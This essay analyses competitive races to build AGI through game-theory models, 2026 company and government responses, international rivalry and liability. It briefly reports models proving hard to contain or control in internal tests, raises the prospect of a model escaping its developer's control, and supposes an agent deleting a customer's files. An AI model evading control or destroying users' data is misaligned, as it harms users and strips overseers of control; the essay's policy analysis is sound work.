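Several economists and philosophers have modelled a similar race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early model in 2016, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on it.

Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down, so its speed is c − s, and the fastest team wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between the teams.

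Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and call the leader's advantage Δ (delta). If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth s − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The follower therefore has no reason to overtake as long as s is no higher than

Δ/e.

The table shows the chance of disaster when the leader is as careful as it can be without losing. If it were any more careful, the follower would cut its own safety and win.

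| | Enmity of 0.3 | Enmity of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Lead of 0.3 | 0% | 50% |
| Lead of 0.1 | 67% | 83% |

A productivity gain can make the race safer or more dangerous. If AI doubles both teams' capabilities, the lead doubles too, and the leader can be more careful. If AI mainly helps the follower catch up, the lead shrinks and the race becomes more dangerous, even though neither team cares less about safety. Armstrong and colleagues also found that extra teams can add to the danger, and that the danger rises when teams know more about each other's capabilities.

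Making safety work more efficient may not help much. Robert Trager and colleagues have studied how competitors can use such gains to move faster instead. For example, two laboratories might each have 60 engineers working on safety and 40 on speed. A new testing tool then lets 40 people do the safety work of 60. If both laboratories move the other 20 to speed, each has 50% more people working on it, but neither gains on the other and neither system is any safer. If the extra speed also produces more powerful systems before anyone understands them, the tool has increased the danger. This is a form of risk compensation, but here both laboratories might have preferred to keep the extra safety.

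### When more resources make a race safer

The model closest to the question of productivity gains is in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026). In the model, each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance that its AGI causes a catastrophe. If AI helps a firm's staff get more done, the firm in effect has more resources to divide.

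More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. If the number of firms is below a critical level, extra resources also lower the chance that AGI is catastrophic when it arrives, but above that level they raise it.

The critical number is the point at which reaching AGI stops being worthwhile, on average, for the firm that gets there. If a safe victory is worth B, a catastrophe costs L and the chance of catastrophe is d, a firm breaks even when

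d = B/(B + L).

With B at 1 and L at 4, that is a 20% chance. Each additional firm raises d, because firms put a larger share of their resources into speed when the same total is split among more of them. If d were 12% with two firms, 17% with three and 23% with four, the cutoff would lie between three and four firms. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the cutoff depends on the size of the prize, the size of the loss and how strongly each new rival pushes the others towards speed.

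Dziuda explains in an article from UChicago Harris (2026) that firms above the cutoff race because a catastrophe would hurt them whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win. Suppose two firms face a 30% chance of catastrophe whoever wins. A firm that stays out gets nothing if its rival succeeds safely and loses 4 in a catastrophe, so its expected payoff is −1.2. A firm that races has an even chance of winning, which adds 0.5 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.35 and raises its expected payoff to −0.85. Racing is better than staying out, although both firms would be better off if nobody built AGI.

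The choice can change if a rival responds to restraint. If the remaining firm, no longer under pressure, took enough care to lower the chance of catastrophe to 20%, the other firm would lose only 0.8 by staying out, slightly less than by racing. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues similarly find that a firm can sometimes gain by committing to go more slowly, if its rivals believe the commitment. They also see merit in fewer firms and in a publicly funded AI project that puts safety before speed.

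AI productivity gains could make AI development safer if only a few firms were competing, but would make it more dangerous if many were. Nobody has measured whether the real industry has few enough competitors for the gains to improve safety. AI firms also differ widely in money and skill, and a gain that one firm gets months before the others may matter more than a gain they all share.

Even the effect of adding rivals depends on the model. In Polborn's earlier one, every developer finishes a product and they then compete for customers or power. Looser safety limits make a product stronger, but the loosest limits anyone chooses determine the danger for everyone. With N developers, no level of caution lasts unless loosening the limits by a further 1% would cut the chance of survival by at least

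(N−1)απ / (N(N+π)) %.

Here π is the value of winning relative to the loss from a catastrophe, for the developer that most wants to win, and α measures how much loosening limits improves a developer's odds of winning. If π is 0.1 and α is 1, two developers keep loosening their limits until another 1% would cut the chance of survival by 0.024%, while ten developers stop at 0.009%. Two is the worst number of developers, because a slight advantage matters less against more rivals. If α is 20, a slight advantage almost decides the contest, and with the same π two developers keep loosening until another 1% would cut the chance of survival by 0.48%.

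Polborn is an author of both models, which differ in what the firms compete for. In the 2026 model, firms race and only being first matters, while competition in the earlier model has no end point. AI companies today compete in both ways. They sell rival products at the same time, and some of their leaders also expect whoever reaches AGI first to gain a lasting advantage. In both models, a single developer would be more careful than two.

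### Whether there is a trap at all

Matthew Barnett doubts that competition explains much of why AI companies move fast. In a comment on Sharpe's *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* (2025), Barnett argues that these companies can't push extinction onto other people the way a factory dumps waste into a river, because their founders and staff would die too. He adds that the main benefits, such as higher incomes and medical advances, would be widely shared. On this view, companies move fast because they think the risk is low or the benefits are large, and would do so even without rivals.

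Laboratories share the danger, as Barnett says, but each gains individually from being ahead. Suppose a laboratory head values winning at 20 and survival at 100. Skipping a safety test adds one percentage point to the chance that the laboratory's system kills everyone, an expected loss of 1, and ten points to its chance of winning, an expected gain of 2. The head therefore skips the test. A rival does the same, which makes the odds even again but leaves the risk one point higher. After ten such rounds, the risk is ten points higher and nobody is ahead, even though each decision made sense to the person who made it.

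If companies feel trapped by competition, they should want rules that slow everyone down. Some AI leaders have called for stronger regulation while investing billions in development, and Bueno de Mesquita thinks common rules may appeal to them because such rules reduce the pressure to cut corners. These calls are only weak evidence that companies feel trapped, since companies give up little by asking for regulation and strict rules can also keep out smaller competitors.

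### What companies and governments did in 2026

In November 2026 Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, but added that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

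A company that holds back a model gives up sales, but holding it back may not slow the race, because the company can still use the model for its own research. Staff at the two companies were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. That would protect the public from misuse by customers, but not from a model that escapes its developer's control, and outsiders would know less about what models the companies had.

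The US government can now hold back releases too. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary system that gives officials access to top models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by Lawfare in October, calls this a licensing system in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

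If the government held every company to the same standard, it could remove much of the fear that a careful company will lose to a careless one. Withdrawing one company's models doesn't do this, and may send its customers to competitors. Controlling releases also does little about models that companies use only internally.

Agreements between countries have been weaker. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, the signatories set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. A promise to be careful makes rivals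 more careful only if they can check that it is being kept, and they can check little when testing is promised only "where appropriate".

Banks feel a milder version of the same pressure. Most of those surveyed by the American Bankers Association, a trade group, thought doing nothing with AI was riskier than adopting it, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA survey* (2026). They feared losing their competitive edge and becoming more dependent on suppliers. Even so, they were adopting it cautiously, preferring uses such as document review and compliance testing, where AI supports a person's judgement, to letting it deal with customers or make decisions alone. Competition seems to have pushed these banks to use AI but not to use it recklessly, at least by their own account.

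### Races between countries

A government can stop its own companies from racing, but it may hesitate if a foreign rival would keep racing. RAND, an American research organisation, modelled the international race to AGI, and its results suggest that incentives will continue to favour acceleration.

In the comments on Sharpe's essay, Shulman argues that a closer race between the United States and China would leave less time for safety work. If making a system safe takes nine months, a country with a 12-month lead can do the work and stay ahead, but a country with a three-month lead can't. Shulman therefore supports international agreements that restrain both sides but opposes an early American pause without such an agreement, because the pause could use up the lead before it is most useful.

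Another commenter, Larks, replies that a pause might not tighten the race. The other country could get far enough ahead to have time to be careful, it could feel less hurried and pause too, or it could slow down because it had been copying the leader's models. Shulman accepts that these are possible but expects the gap to narrow on balance. The disagreement is partly about how much the follower depends on the leader, which researchers could study by tracking how quickly each country reproduces the other's advances.

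### When safety pays

Competition can also reward safety. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that fierce competition should lead AI companies to invest considerably in preventing many kinds of accident. If an AI agent deletes a customer's files, the customer can switch to another supplier, so the company that built the agent has a strong reason to fix it.

Self-driving cars provide a documented case. In October 2023, a car in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a company owned mostly by General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and dragged her along the road. California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business. Kapoor and Narayanan believe the suspension was a big part of why Cruise fell behind Waymo. They think safety problems also contributed to the failure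 of Uber's self-driving project.

Cruise faced consequences for its accident because the harm was visible and a regulator could take its cars off the road. Neither condition is certain to hold for the largest risks, and a company that takes those risks gains on a more careful rival whenever nothing goes wrong. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that AI companies neglect research into catastrophic risks, and cites a growing number of reports that leading firms have rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities.

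The law can make a company pay for harm to others, but only up to what the company owns. Consider a firm worth $100 billion that could earn an extra $2 billion by releasing a system early, with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the early release is a bad deal for society. But the firm can lose at most $100 billion, so its own expected loss is $1 billion and the release still looks profitable. A law that required the firm to insure against the full damage would change its decision, if an insurer able to pay $1 trillion existed.

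Liability may still help prevent disasters too large for anyone to pay for. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which firms release AGI as fast as possible even though they expect to lose by it, and finds that well-designed liability can deter them. The argument is that an AI system that pursues the wrong goals could cause either a disaster that people survive or one that they don't, and the firm that releases it can't know in advance which it will be. If courts would make the firm pay heavily for a survivable disaster, it has a reason to prevent both kinds.

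Legal liability works only if survivable disasters are likely enough to worry the firm and its competitors face the same law. A company that expects to gain decisive power from winning may not fear being sued, and a government that builds AGI itself is unlikely to let anyone sue it.
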